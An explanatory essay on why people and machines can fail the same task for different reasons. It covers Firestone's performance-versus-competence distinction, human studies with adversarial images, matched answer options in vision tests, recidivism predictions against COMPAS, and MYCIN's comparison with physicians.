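In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone argued that people and machines can fail the same task for different reasons. How a system does on a particular occasion (its performance) depends on what it knows or is able to do (its competence), but also on things like eyesight, memory and the permitted answers. A student who knows the answer can still do badly if they can't read the question. GPT-6 Astra's very different scores on the same games in two harnesses illustrate this distinction.

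Firestone gives the example of abstract patterns that image classifiers label "guitar". A person can say that such a picture is a pattern that looks a bit like a guitar, but a classifier's list of answers doesn't include that option. When he and Zhou showed people such images and asked them to guess the machine's label from a few options, people did much better than chance. People can therefore see part of what the machine detected, and the difference between "is a guitar" and "looks like a guitar" comes partly from the question each was asked.

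People's accuracy also depends on how long they can look. People who can study a picture for as long as they like are rarely fooled by the tiny changes that mislead classifiers. But when Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, the changes made them more likely to choose the wrong category. Unlimited viewing time may be appropriate when comparing a program with a radiologist, but not with a driver who has to brake.

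Researchers can also give people and machines the same options and preparation. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, people chose from 12 categories after 24 practice trials with other objects. The researchers converted the networks' answers into the same 12 categories and, in one version of the test, also gave the networks practice with fragmented pictures.

How well people do against a formula can depend on whether they get feedback. In 2018, Dressel and Farid gave people without legal training short descriptions of defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. The group's combined predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use. Two years later, Lin and colleagues repeated the study and found that people had done so well partly because they were told after each case whether they had been right. Without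 this feedback, or when people and formulas both had more information about each defendant, the formulas did better than people. Judges rarely learn promptly what became of the people they release, so the version without feedback is closer to a real court.

Whether a program does better than people can depend as much on which people it is compared with as on the task. MYCIN, for example, outscored practising physicians but only matched specialists. A hospital with one junior doctor on the night shift needs to know whether a program would do better than that doctor would on that shift, with the same records and the same few minutes to decide.
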